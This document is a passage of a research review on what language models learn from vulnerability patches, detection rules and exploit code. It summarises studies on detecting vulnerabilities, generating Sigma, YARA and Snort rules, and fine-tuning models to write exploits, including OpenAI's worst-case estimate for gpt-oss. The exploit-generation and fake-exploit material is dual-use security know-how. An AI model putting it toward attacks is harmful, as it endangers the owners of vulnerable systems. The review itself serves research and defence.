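Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation in 2025 with 18 pretrained models. To make sure the models had not seen the answers, they collected a new test set of 646 vulnerable and 24,890 harmless functions from commits made between October 2023 and October 2024. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of vulnerable functions detected and the share of harmless functions cleared. A detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

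PDBERT had the best result, 71.3%. It has only 125 million parameters, and its pretraining included predicting how one part of a program depends on another. It found 61% of the flaws, but its precision was 8%, or more than eleven false alarms for each real flaw it found. The team also tested GPT-5 Mini, without fine-tuning, on the newest part of the data, and it did worse than most of the fine-tuned models.

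Li's team also compared the same models with and without training on patch-derived labels. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model they tested had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% when given only instructions. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions from PrimeVul, it reached 70.5%, finding more flaws and raising fewer false alarms. CodeLlama-7B rose from 49.9% to 69.5%, but it had flagged almost every function before fine-tuning, so much of its gain may come from learning not to do that.

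These gains suggest that the patches taught the models something that carried over to newer code, though it isn't clear what. Replacing all variable names and strings with placeholders lowered balanced accuracy by only about 1%, so the models were not just matching names. But inverting a condition and swapping its two branches, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, lowered performance by 15.8% on average. The new test set also used the old labelling rule, which counts every changed function as vulnerable.

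Cichoń and Dmitruk updated the paired test in September 2026. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six sets of pairs, and 61 smaller open models on the largest set. The seven got between 6% and 25% of pairs right, depending on the model and the set. On 1,000 pairs from the largest set, Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and reversed only 1.9%, which is clearly better than chance, but it gave both versions the same verdict in 80% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven but got only 11.1% of the pairs right, because it flagged both versions 82% of the time. Seven open models with extra training for security work had net scores between −3 and +4 points.

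Some of the missing information was present inside the models. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answer. On pairs whose versions were almost equal in length, the probe typically rated the flawed version as more vulnerable than the repaired one in 78% of cases, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. The stated verdicts of six of the models, scored the same way, reached between 50% and 57%. However, the probe fell to about 55% on pairs where the patch had removed code, so it seems to have detected mainly that a patch had added something.

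A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), leading models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for detecting vulnerabilities. The scores fell to between 29% and 50% when the models also had to identify the cause. Naming the relevant CWE type in the prompt generally helped, especially for the stronger models.

### Recognising the patch itself

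In a related task, the model receives the whole code change and predicts whether it fixes a vulnerability. This should be easier in one respect, since the input includes both the old and new lines. It would also help defenders identify urgent updates, because many projects publish a fix before anyone announces the flaw.

Loose and colleagues trained 270 models on this task in 2026, ranging from 125 million to 80 billion parameters. Many earlier systems had taken the commit message as input along with the code, and most of their performance turned out to come from the message. CodeBERT, a small model, reached an F1 of 0.88 with both, 0.86 with the message alone and 0.64 with the code alone. Scores that depend on the message are a poor measure of what a model has learned about code, partly because some datasets were built by searching messages for keywords, which silent fixes usually lack.

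Even the code-only score was too high, because the same projects appeared in the training and test data. When the team put each project in only one of the two sets, CodeBERT's F1 fell to 0.53. Larger models did better, but every model fine-tuned on code alone missed at least 80% of the fixes when the team limited false alarms to 0.5%.

The team also varied the patches used to train their largest model, testing it on the same CVE-linked fixes each time. When trained only on CVE-linked C and C++ fixes, the model missed 81% of the test fixes under the false-alarm limit. Adding fixes from other advisories raised this to 85%, and adding fixes labelled by automated tools raised it to 90%. Only the largest collection, which included more CVE-linked fixes from other programming languages, brought the figure back down, to 80%. The differences are modest and come from a single split of the data, but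 they suggest that adding patches without a CVE can make the model worse at detecting vulnerability fixes.

In 54% of 50 CVE-linked fixes that this model had missed, the team found no decisive sign of a security fix in the changed lines. For example, a patch to Heimdal, a network authentication system, corrected a check in one function to prevent a crash in another function that the patch did not touch. The team tried adding the lines that fed data into the changed ones, and also tried a system that drew on the rest of the repository, but neither solved the problem. The second approach raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.66 on the CVE-linked fixes for which it could run, but it still missed 91% under the false-alarm limit.

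Large models can also recognise a patch because they have memorised it. Loose's team gave Claude Opus 4.7 only the code change, without web access, and it repeatedly returned the correct CVE number or commit identifier. So the model has memorised at least some public patches and their records. This makes tests on public patches unreliable for such models, because a right answer may come from memorisation.

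### What agents change

The tests above mostly give a model a fragment of code and ask whether it is vulnerable. An AI agent can instead read a whole repository, follow calls between functions, compile the program and run it. Current agents with this access find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An agent that suspected `set_name` could look up its callers, see whether any of them limits the length, and test the program with a long name. So a classifier that scores poorly may still have learned from patches what a missing check looks like, but be unable to tell from one function whether it matters.

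Human experts need the same context. Loose's team spent most of their time during the manual checks working out how the rest of the system behaved, and they suggest using agents to gather this information as needed. Risse and colleagues proposed that a detector should produce a test that triggers the flaw, which would also show whether the flaw is real. A model can also score higher without new training if it is used better. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of cooperating agents that writes down how the code should behave, then checks the code against that description. It got 64% of PrimeVul's pairs right, whereas the best result they knew of for a single untuned model on any public set of pairs was about 22%.

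The classifiers also used only a small part of what a patch contains. A detection dataset labels each function only as vulnerable or not, so the model never has to predict the line the patch adds, as it would if it trained on the before-and-after pair as text. A patch can also help grade a model's reasoning. *From SFT to RL* (2026) uses patches and CVE descriptions to write a checklist for each function, covering the type of flaw, the lines that matter and how the flaw arises. A second model then grades the detector's explanation against the checklist. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 7.5% on pairs where a judge also checked the explanation. A model of the same size tuned with reinforcement learning scored 21.1%, close to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

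The success of agents at finding flaws doesn't show that they learned to do so from patches, either. An agent that finds a flaw may be relying on general programming skill, on practice with tasks that have automatic tests, or on the thousands of fixes in its pretraining data. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without the patches, then have both search the same repositories.

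## What do models learn from detection rules?

The patch datasets in the previous section contain labelled examples but no explanation of what makes code vulnerable. A detection rule contains an explicit condition for identifying an attack, but not the data its author tested it on. A model trained on rules could therefore learn how experts describe attacks, but it would get little evidence of how well those descriptions detect attacks in practice.

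### The main families of rules

| Family | What the rule inspects | Example of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Log records | A program starting with a suspicious command |
| YARA | Files | A sequence of bytes known from a piece of malware |
| Snort, Suricata | Network traffic | A request with unusual content sent to a web server |
| Semgrep, CodeQL | Source code | A copy whose length nothing checks |

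Analysts write Sigma rules in a plain-text format with named fields, and software translates them into the query languages of different monitoring products. A YARA rule lists strings or byte sequences and specifies which of them a file must contain. A Snort or Suricata rule begins with a protocol, addresses and ports, followed by options that describe the content to look for. Semgrep patterns resemble the code they match, while CodeQL queries can also follow a value from one function to another. A CodeQL query could look for a caller that passes `set_name` an unbounded length.

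### A rule for repeated failed logins

The Sigma rule below has two parts. The first selects failed logins, which Windows records as event 4625. The second raises an alarm when one account has ten or more of them within five minutes.

```yaml
title: Failed login
name: failed_login
logsource:
    product: windows
    service: security
detection:
    selection:
        EventID: 4625
    condition: selection
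---
title: Many failed logins for one account
correlation:
    type: event_count
    rules:
        - failed_login
    group-by:
        - TargetUserName
    timespan: 5m
    condition:
        gte: 10
```

People also fail to log in for innocent reasons. Somebody who has just changed a password may get it wrong five times, and a backup program that still uses the old one may fail all night. The threshold therefore trades missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose an office has 20 password-guessing attacks in a month (all the figures in this table are invented):

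| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 60 | 24% |
| 10 | 16 of 20 | 6 | 73% |
| 50 | 7 of 20 | 1 | 88% |

The right choice depends on how much time the analysts have. False alarms are a serious problem. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes analysts who receive so many alerts that they struggle to pick out the real threats.

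The rule contains only the threshold, 10, and not the reasoning behind it. A model that trains on many such rules can learn which thresholds are common, but not how to choose one for a particular office. Sigma has optional fields for an alert's severity and known harmless causes, so some rules do include a little of their authors' reasoning.

### Rules as instruction data

Another model can write the missing reasoning. In *CyberPal.AI* (2025), Levi, Allouche and colleagues at IBM turned public security databases and other expert material, including more than 3,000 Sigma rules, into about 400,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned three models on them. For each rule, a program extracted the fields and passed them to a "teacher" model with an explanation of each field's meaning. The teacher wrote answers for three kinds of task: explaining step by step how the rule detects an attack,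 identifying the type of attack from the signs in the rule, and writing a rule from a description.

The team also used 400 rules from QRadar, IBM's monitoring product. Each came with the attacker tactic or technique it detects, taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack methods, and the teacher model explained why the rule matched it. Another model checked the explanations, but they are a language model's reconstruction, and a rule's author may have had other reasons.

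The fine-tuned models scored an average of 17 to 24 points higher on eight tests the team built and 9 to 10 points higher on seven public tests. Only one of the fifteen tests used detection rules. Models had to match QRadar rules to attacker tactics or techniques, and scores rose from 52% to 67% for Mistral, from 55% to 65% for Phi-3 and from 60% to 64% for Llama 3. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 146 questions, which would make Llama 3's gain six questions. Models did not have to write a rule in any of the tests.

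These results are weak evidence of what models learn from detection rules, because the rules were a small part of the training data. Sigma and QRadar rules accounted for 9,729 of the first 152,874 instructions, or about 6%. The team then generated another 250,000 instructions from other sources, which cut the rules' share to roughly 2.4%.

A follow-up paper, *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025), came closer to separating the causes. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on the original instructions raised its average score on nine tests from 65.2 to 68.6, and rewriting the answers with more detailed reasoning raised it to 72.7. The team varied the format of the answers, the use of web search and the model that did the rewriting, but did not remove the rules or any other single source. No study appears to have trained a model on a broad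 security corpus with and without its detection rules, so their separate effect is unknown.

### Training on rules alone

The closest study to such a test is *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026), which used only rules. It turned 3,635 Sigma rules into 7,663 examples and fine-tuned two models on them. Each rule was assigned to training or testing before the examples were made, so the same rule could not appear in both. A judge model scored the answers to 188 rule-writing tasks from 0 to 10. Fine-tuning raised Mistral 7B's score from 4.61 to 8.17 and Phi-4's from 6.82 to 8.03. The best model tested without this training, gpt-oss-20b, scored 7.88.

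Some of Mistral's gain came from learning the format, since its score for valid syntax rose from 3.84 to 9.29. Phi-4's results are more informative because it already wrote mostly valid rules. Its syntax score hardly changed (7.89 to 8.17), but its score for detection logic rose from 6.20 to 8.01 and its score for avoiding overly broad conditions rose from 6.28 to 7.90. Phi-4 therefore seems to have learned more than the format from the rules.

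It is hard to judge how much more the models learned, because each prompt included the log source, the field names, some of the values and the expression that combined them, all taken from the correct rule. Phi-4 may mainly have learned to use all of these hints. In one example, the correct rule required both a particular program and a pattern in its command line. The fine-tuned Mistral kept both conditions, while gpt-oss-20b kept only the pattern, so its rule would have flagged unrelated programs.

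The training and test data may also have contained close variants of the same rule. The judge was gpt-oss-20b itself, although any bias towards its own answers would have made the fine-tuned models look worse. More importantly, Davaslioglu and Kompella compared training on rules with no extra training, not with training on the same amount of other security text. They also tested only rule writing, so it is unknown whether the models became better at other tasks, such as finding flaws in code.

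### Examples in the prompt

A model can also use rules without training on them. In *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*, Meng, Le and colleagues (2026) had one model write rules for Splunk, Elastic and Snort from 900 descriptions. It worked with no examples, with 15 random rules in the same language, or with 15 rules chosen for their relevance. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the results in pairs, and the team converted its verdicts into a score ξ for each method. The difference between two scores gives the expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win:

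$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

Using no examples scored 0, random examples scored 1.17, and examples chosen by the best method scored 2.11. These scores mean that random examples beat no examples about 76% of the time, and the best method's examples did so about 89% of the time. Most of the random examples had nothing to do with the attack in question, so they probably helped by showing the language's syntax and conventions.

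The original human rules scored 3.08 and would beat the best method about 73% of the time. That comparison favours the human rules because the descriptions came from them. The judge compared the text of the rules without running them.

The case for training on rules is weaker if examples in a prompt can supply much of what a model needs. A result from Microsoft also suggests that such training may be less necessary. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read threat reports, query logs and write rules. Giving a smaller model prepared background information closed 33% of the gap between it and a larger one.

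### Learning from rules that a program can test

Since software can run a rule on samples and count the errors, a model can also learn from its own attempts. In *Vulnerability Patch Verification for Military Software Systems Through AI-Driven Code-Level Rule Generation*, Antar, Ding and colleagues at Queen's University, McGill University and Canada's defence research agency used this approach to check whether a program contains a patch. Version numbers are unreliable for this, because a supplier may repair a flaw without changing the number. The researchers had models write YARA rules that match the unpatched machine code. For `set_name`, such a rule might match the copy without the comparison that the patch puts before it.

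The model received the CVE description, advisories, patch commits and sometimes a proof of concept. It wrote several rules for each flaw, and a program scored them. The team then trained the model on pairs of answers, making the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely. In the first phase, the score depended only on whether the answer contained a valid rule. The second phase added how well the rule worked:

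$$R_M(y) = \gamma\,[\alpha P(y) + \beta S(y)] + \delta F_1(y)$$

Here P is 1 if the program could extract a rule from the answer y, S is 1 if the rule's syntax is valid, and F₁ measures its performance on labelled programs. The Greek letters are weights.

The experiment covered 1,466 vulnerable software records and 4,218 program files, plus 10,000 unrelated files to test for false alarms.

| Model | F1 before training | F1 after syntax phase | F1 after both phases | Final precision | Final recall |
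|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.037 | 0.522 | 0.874 | 78.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 0.024 | 0.719 | 0.937 | 89.3% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.069 | 0.671 | 0.888 | 86.6% | 91.2% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.749 | 0.928 | 90.1% | 95.6% |

Before training, about 98% of the matches from Llama 3.3's rules were wrong. After both phases of training, about 22% were wrong, and the rules missed fewer than 1% of the unpatched files. The paper mentions a training set but does not describe a separate set of flaws for testing, so these final figures may be too optimistic, partly because the models may have been tested on the same flaws they were trained on.

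Even so, the improvement came from patches and other records of the flaws, together with automatic scoring, rather than from human-written rules. A developer with enough labelled samples may therefore not need a large collection of expert rules.

### How often generated rules fail

Valid syntax is a poor guide to whether a rule is useful. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked 27 open models from early 2025 or before to write Snort rules. Of the 2,871 results that looked like Snort rules, 1,863 compiled, many only after the model had received error messages. Ten people with experience of systems like Snort then assessed rules from one of the best models and approved 37.5% of them. They mostly complained that the rules were too general and would flag normal traffic. One rule had a message about password guessing, but its condition matched a different kind of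 traffic. Another rule treated 100 events in 300 seconds as an attack, and a reviewer doubted that this was enough, since such a threshold is hard to choose without knowing the traffic.

Di Filippo and colleagues also found signs that the models had memorised public rules. The opening parts of the generated rules resembled those in Emerging Threats, a large public collection, and some rules contained addresses that appeared nowhere in the task. But they typically had only three to five options, and seldom included the more precise options that public rules use to avoid false alarms. If the models saw public rules in pretraining, they learned the general outline better than the details. This evidence is indirect because it rests on resemblance.

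Studies that ran the rules report a wide range of errors. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) compared systems that write Suricata rules. RuleXploit's rules detected 72.7% of attacks but flagged 5.3% of harmless communications. Rules from GRIDAI, in which several models write and repair rules together, detected 69.5% and flagged 0.5%. In the paper's own system, a model fills in a structured description, which an ordinary program then converts into a rule. Its rules detected 81.5% with no false alarms. The detection tests used the same recorded attacks that the systems had used to write the rules, so they don't show how well the rules would catch variations.

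In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), 65 of the 452 YARA rules generated by a language model matched no malicious packages, and about 80% matched fewer than ten.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule-writing agent at the email security company Sublime Security with the company's own experts. The researchers removed one human rule at a time from the agent's reference material, gave the agent a single malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked for a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails. Across eleven cases, the human rules caught malicious emails 3,345 times with 66 false alarms, and the agent's rules caught them 740 times with 16 false alarms. The agent's rules were much narrower, but about 2% of the alarms were false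 in both groups. All 16 of the agent's false alarms came from one rule, about emails impersonating the company Coinbase. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since the experts had seen many examples of each kind of attack and the agent started from one.

### Defensive, but still dual use

Detection rules are the most defensive kind of security code. An exploit triggers a flaw and a patch shows where one was, but most rules only describe the traces an attack leaves. Whoever wrote the failed-login rule had to know that password guessing causes failed logins, but not how to guess passwords well. A bad rule can miss an attack or waste analysts' time, but running it doesn't break into anything.

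Some families of rules are closer to offensive work than others. Semgrep and CodeQL rules often look for flaws instead of attacks, and they work just as well on other people's code. The rules from Antar and colleagues identify programs that lack a patch, so owners can use them to find what to update, but attackers could also use them to find targets. A network rule for a particular CVE usually has to describe part of what the attacker sends. This often reveals little new, because most of the rules Shoaib and colleagues examined came out after a public exploit. Public rules of any kind also show attackers what defenders are watching for.

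Training on rules could also teach a model things that are useful for attacks. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues warn that malicious users could misuse their models' security knowledge, even though the training focused on defence. Their reported tests cover defensive work and general security knowledge, so they do not measure how much the training would help an attacker.

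## What does training on exploit code change?

Exploits are the most likely of the three kinds of security code to teach a model something an attacker could use. Many exploits in public archives don't work, and few people check them, although exploits should be the easiest of the three to check because each one either triggers the flaw or doesn't.

### What public archives contain

Some exploit archives have editors who test each submission. Others are bug trackers, where the exploit is one attachment in a longer report. Many exploits are in ordinary code repositories that nobody reviews.

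*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* gathered 470,921 public reports from 13 sources. About 68% demonstrated the flaw with a program, and the rest gave an input to paste in or a list of steps. Together, the reports covered 21.1% of all CVEs, far more than the 4% in Householder's 2020 count, at least partly because this study included demonstrations without code.

Public demonstrations existed for 43.8% of CVEs involving code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run text as code, compared with 10.3% of those involving out-of-bounds reads. The types of flaw demonstrated more often tend to be easy to exploit and to follow a recurring pattern, while the others often depend on a particular configuration or have no visible effect. Some finders also withhold exploits for flaws that vendors haven't fixed. Training data from these archives would therefore contain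 many more examples of the easier kinds of attack than of the harder ones.

About 30% of the information the researchers looked for was missing. Nearly every report had a title and an author, but only 58% included the steps for triggering the flaw, and only 0.8% included a way to tell that the attempt had worked. The last figure is low partly because people often prove success with a screenshot or a video, and many archives accept only text. Text from these reports will therefore rarely show a model what success looks like.

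Security researchers then tried to reproduce 150 of the flaws from the reports. They managed 42 using the reports alone, and 118 after combining several sources, drawing on their own knowledge and asking language models for help. The results differed by form:

| Form of demonstration | Flaws | Reproduced from the reports alone | Reproduced in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 83 | 34 | 79 |
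| Input or written steps | 67 | 8 | 39 |

This fits the argument that code preserves details that prose leaves out. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the two groups contained different flaws, and the ones people demonstrate by hand may be harder to reproduce. Even with a program, the researchers needed extra help in most cases.

### Fake exploits

Some public exploits are labeled as demonstrations of a particular CVE but steal data from the user's own computer or install malware on it. Security professionals are likely victims because they download exploits to test their clients' systems.

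The best-known estimate of how common malicious repositories are was much too high. In October 2022, researchers at Leiden University reported that 4,893 of 47,313 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub were malicious, or 10.3%, a figure that the security company Bitdefender and others repeated. The June 2023 revision of their paper, *Beyond the Surface* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022), lowered the count to 899 of 47,285, or 1.9%. The number of stars or copies a repository had did not help identify the malicious ones.

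*SecurePoC*, a later study by the same team (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025), estimated that 508 of 20,423 distinct repositories were malicious, about 2.5%. The team calls this a lower bound because it relied on only two kinds of evidence. An analyst checked a sample by hand and confirmed malicious content in only 33 of the 101 repositories that automated scanners had flagged, so a count based on scanners alone can be about three times too high. The researchers started with 92,602 repositories and had 20,423 left after removing identical copies.

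Training on a malicious exploit teaches a model to associate a CVE number with a program unrelated to the flaw. The exploit doesn't attack the model, because training doesn't run the code. At about 2%, malicious exploits are a smaller problem than merely useless ones.

Useless exploits are much more common than malicious ones. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck, which reviews new exploits by hand, used to accept about 51% of those on GitHub but accepted about 45% in the first eight months of 2026. The most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit, only a summary, a placeholder or a program that checks whether a system is vulnerable. Fakes written by language models were the second most common reason, and malicious code made up a small share. According to CIO Dive, VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in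 2025, 16.5% more than in 2024, and much of the increase was AI-generated code that often didn't work.

Peterson examines one AI-generated fake exploit for a flaw in a widely used network library. It had a plausible structure and a long description, but it lacked a step needed for its data to reach the flawed code. A model trained on many such fakes could learn what exploits look like without learning how to make one work.

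### Fine-tuning a small model on exploits

In June 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco published *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a direct test of what a model gains from training on exploits. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on edited versions of public exploits. They then gave it information about flaws that were not in the training data and asked it to write a proof of concept for each.

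The test had 46 cases with remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine, and 22 with path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to expose. Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each answer out of 26 points across eight criteria by comparing it with a published exploit for the same flaw, but nobody ran the answers.

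| Criterion | Maximum | Remote code execution, before → after | Path traversal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy | 5 | 0.77 → 1.03 | 2.06 → 1.46 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 1.04 → 1.76 | 2.16 → 2.10 |
| Safety of the demonstration | 4 | 1.93 → 2.80 | 3.49 → 2.64 |
| Proof of success | 4 | 1.31 → 1.47 | 2.68 → 1.89 |
| Clarity of logic | 3 | 0.90 → 1.18 | 1.98 → 1.48 |
| Guards against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
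| Implementation quality | 2 | 0.37 → 0.64 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.55 |
| Published total | 26 | 6.58 → 9.38 | 13.53 → 10.18 |

The total rose by about 43% for remote code execution and fell by about 25% for path traversal. The published final total for path traversal is 10.18, but the individual scores add up to 10.86, so the fall may have been somewhat smaller.

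Chen and colleagues suggest that remote code execution often requires several steps, so a model benefits from learning to reason through them, while path traversal follows simple patterns that a model can memorise. If so, the training taught the model to overcomplicate path traversal. They also mention that some badly configured training runs had the opposite effect, improving results on path traversal and worsening them on remote code execution. The published figures come from the best of many runs, so the split between the two types of flaw may be due as much to the choice of run as to the exploit code.

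The path traversal baseline is also suspiciously high. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 13.53, while the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 9.84. With 22 test cases, chance could have raised the smaller model's baseline, which would explain some of its apparent loss after fine-tuning.

### Exploitation or presentation?

Targeting accuracy, the criterion closest to skill at exploitation, measures whether the program targets the actual cause of the flaw, by a route that would reach it, in the right version of the software. For remote code execution, the targeting score rose by 0.26 points out of 5, and the documentation score rose by 0.28 out of 1. More than half of the total gain came from reproducibility and the safety of the demonstration, which are scored on clear instructions, realistic inputs and a harmless payload.

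These qualities are useful in a proof of concept, and reproducibility is more than a matter of style, because an exploit that needs luck to work is a worse exploit. But a model could improve on most of these criteria by learning how a tidy demonstration is laid out. This explanation is more likely because editing had made the training examples tidier than the raw archive.

The scoring rules suggest another explanation. An answer without a real, complete exploit got zero on every criterion except proof of success. A model could therefore raise its averages by attempting an exploit more often, even if its attempts were no better. Suppose that a real attempt always averages 3.5 points for safety and 1.4 for targeting, and that training raises the share of real attempts from 55% to 80% (all of these figures are invented). The average scores would then change as follows:

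$$\text{safety: } 0.55 \times 3.5 \approx 1.93 \;\to\; 0.80 \times 3.5 = 2.80$$

$$\text{targeting: } 0.55 \times 1.4 = 0.77 \;\to\; 0.80 \times 1.4 = 1.12$$

The predicted safety scores match the measured ones, and the predicted targeting score after training is slightly higher than the model's actual score of 1.03. Proof of success, the one criterion exempt from the rule, rose by only 0.16. This doesn't prove that the model merely attempted more exploits, and its reproducibility score rose by more than that explanation predicts. But the published averages are compatible with little or no improvement in how well the model targeted each attempt.

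GPT-5's result also suggests that a model's willingness to write exploits affects its score. GPT-5 is much more capable than the small model, but it scored only 4.10 on remote code execution, less than the small model did before fine-tuning. In early tests, GPT-5 had refused more than 82% of requests for exploits. Its marks were close to zero on everything except proof of success, as the scoring rule would produce for answers that contain no exploit.

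Model size mattered at least as much as the extra training. The fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-4o on remote code execution, where GPT-4o scored 7.09, but a 30-billion-parameter model from the fine-tuned model's family scored 10.44 without any training on exploits.

### What scoring without execution can show

A model judge that reads an exploit can detect a missing step, a wrong version number or a payload that would delete files, but it can't reliably determine whether the program works. Comparing the answer with a published exploit helps, but it may penalise a valid attack that uses a different method, and it carries over any mistakes in the published version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can be biased and inconsistent. They recommend running the code as the main test of correctness and using a judge to assess qualities that a pass or fail doesn't capture.

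Running the code isn't enough either if the exploit itself reports whether it succeeded. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had language models write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. In 338 runs, the models produced 116 programs that finished normally and reported success. When the researchers traced which lines of the target had run, they found that only 65 programs had reached the flawed code. The other 51 (44%) could not have exploited the flaw as reported.

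An exploit must reach the flawed code, but that alone doesn't trigger the flaw. Every call to `set_name` reaches the faulty copy, but only a name that is too long causes an overflow. CyberGym, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, uses a stricter test. It runs each exploit against the software before and after the patch, and counts it only if it triggers a memory error in the old version and not in the new one. A 32-character name given to `set_name` would pass this test.

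Nobody appears to have published a result of this kind for the Cisco model. The model may be better at exploitation than its targeting score suggests, or its neater programs may fail as often as the old ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

OpenAI used tests with a definite outcome to estimate how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become after release. Because anyone can modify an open-weight model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-funded attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good at hacking as they could make it.

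The researchers concluded that the extra training made little difference. The model's scores on the hardest hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and on every cyber test it scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the public could use but not download. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with security. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to add significantly to the risk of severe harm.

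Both studies include o3. It scored highest of the 17 models in the Cisco comparison, with 16.96 for remote code execution, but OpenAI considered it well below the High level. A model can evidently write the best-looking exploits in a comparison and still be poor at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

OpenAI's result doesn't directly measure what a model learns from exploit code, because the model was trained by practising on hacking challenges, not on an archive of exploits. The model had already been trained extensively, so the experiment can't show how well it would have done without the security material it had seen before. Wallace and colleagues add that the results were noisy. Their training data was also small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model fairly simple tools, so a more determined attacker might have got further.

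The conclusion also dates from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. Chen and colleagues note that by the following spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities. For reasons unrelated to hacking, developers work to remove the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor planning and clumsy use of tools. A more capable starting model might therefore gain more from training on the same exploits, or need them less.

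## What do models trained for security work learn from their corpora?

Most models built for security work train on broad collections of material, of which exploits, detection rules and patches are only a small part. Researchers have published detailed accounts of four such models. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model and a training dataset from the security company Trend Micro. Foundation-Sec-8B (Kassianik and colleagues) is a Cisco model trained on security text. *SECUREBERT 2.0* (Aghaei, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes another Cisco model, built for searching and classifying documents. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant trained to help security staff.

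| Model | Built on | Training corpus | Code in the corpus | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 billion tokens | Not reported | Seven security tests |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 billion tokens | Not reported | Four security tests, one general test |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | ModernBERT | 13.7 billion tokens | 0.39% | Document search, finding names in text, flaw detection |
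| RedSage | Qwen3 8B | 11.8 billion tokens | Not reported | Nine public security tests, the team's own benchmark, seven general tests |

Web pages make up most of the Primus, SecureBERT 2.0 and RedSage corpora. For Primus, a classifier picked out 2.57 billion tokens of security-related pages, and the team added 191 million tokens of selected documents. About half of the added tokens were vulnerability records, and a third came from security companies' websites. RedSage's 11.8 billion tokens include about 150 million from selected documents, of which 57% is documentation for software tools, 25% covers offensive techniques and 18% is reference knowledge. The RedSage team collected another 700 million tokens of technical standards, tutorials, news and vulnerability records.

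The RedSage total overstates the amount of security text because it includes general educational pages, which the team added to keep the model from forgetting other subjects. These pages equalled 30% of the security pages, or about 23% of the mixture (0.3 ÷ 1.3), before the team removed duplicates.

### How much of the material is code

Only SecureBERT 2.0 comes with a separate count of code. The share is

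$$\frac{53{,}387{,}658}{53{,}387{,}658 + 13{,}623{,}037{,}185} \approx 0.0039$$

or about one token in 256. In the pretraining experiments by Aryabumi's team, reasoning was best with 25% code, about 64 times as much.

About 78% of the code in SecureBERT's training corpus comes from dialogues, such as technical questions and answers, where an explanation probably accompanies it. The collection of vulnerable code contains only 2.1 million tokens, or about one in every 6,400 tokens in the corpus.

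The true share of code may be somewhat higher. Only about one in every 45,000 tokens in the web pages was counted as code, which seems too low for pages about security, so many commands and short snippets were probably counted as text. The model may also have seen the vulnerable code disproportionately often, because the team favoured it early in training.

The other three teams mostly wanted prose. Yu and colleagues wanted to fill a gap left by earlier pretraining for security, most of which had used material such as assembly code. Kassianik and colleagues did not design their model for coding and left security-related coding to future work. RedSage's tool documentation must contain many commands, but the team does not say how many.

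Even a corpus made entirely of code would be small compared with the data these models had already been trained on. Suryanto and colleagues report that the Qwen3 model they started from had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. If only 1% of those were code, that would be 360 billion tokens, about 30 times the whole RedSage corpus.

### Why web filters discard vulnerability records

General web corpora contain a lot of code and security news, but they can lack vulnerability records. Automatic filters that remove spam, broken pages and foreign-language text can also remove CVE records, because a record can look like any of these.

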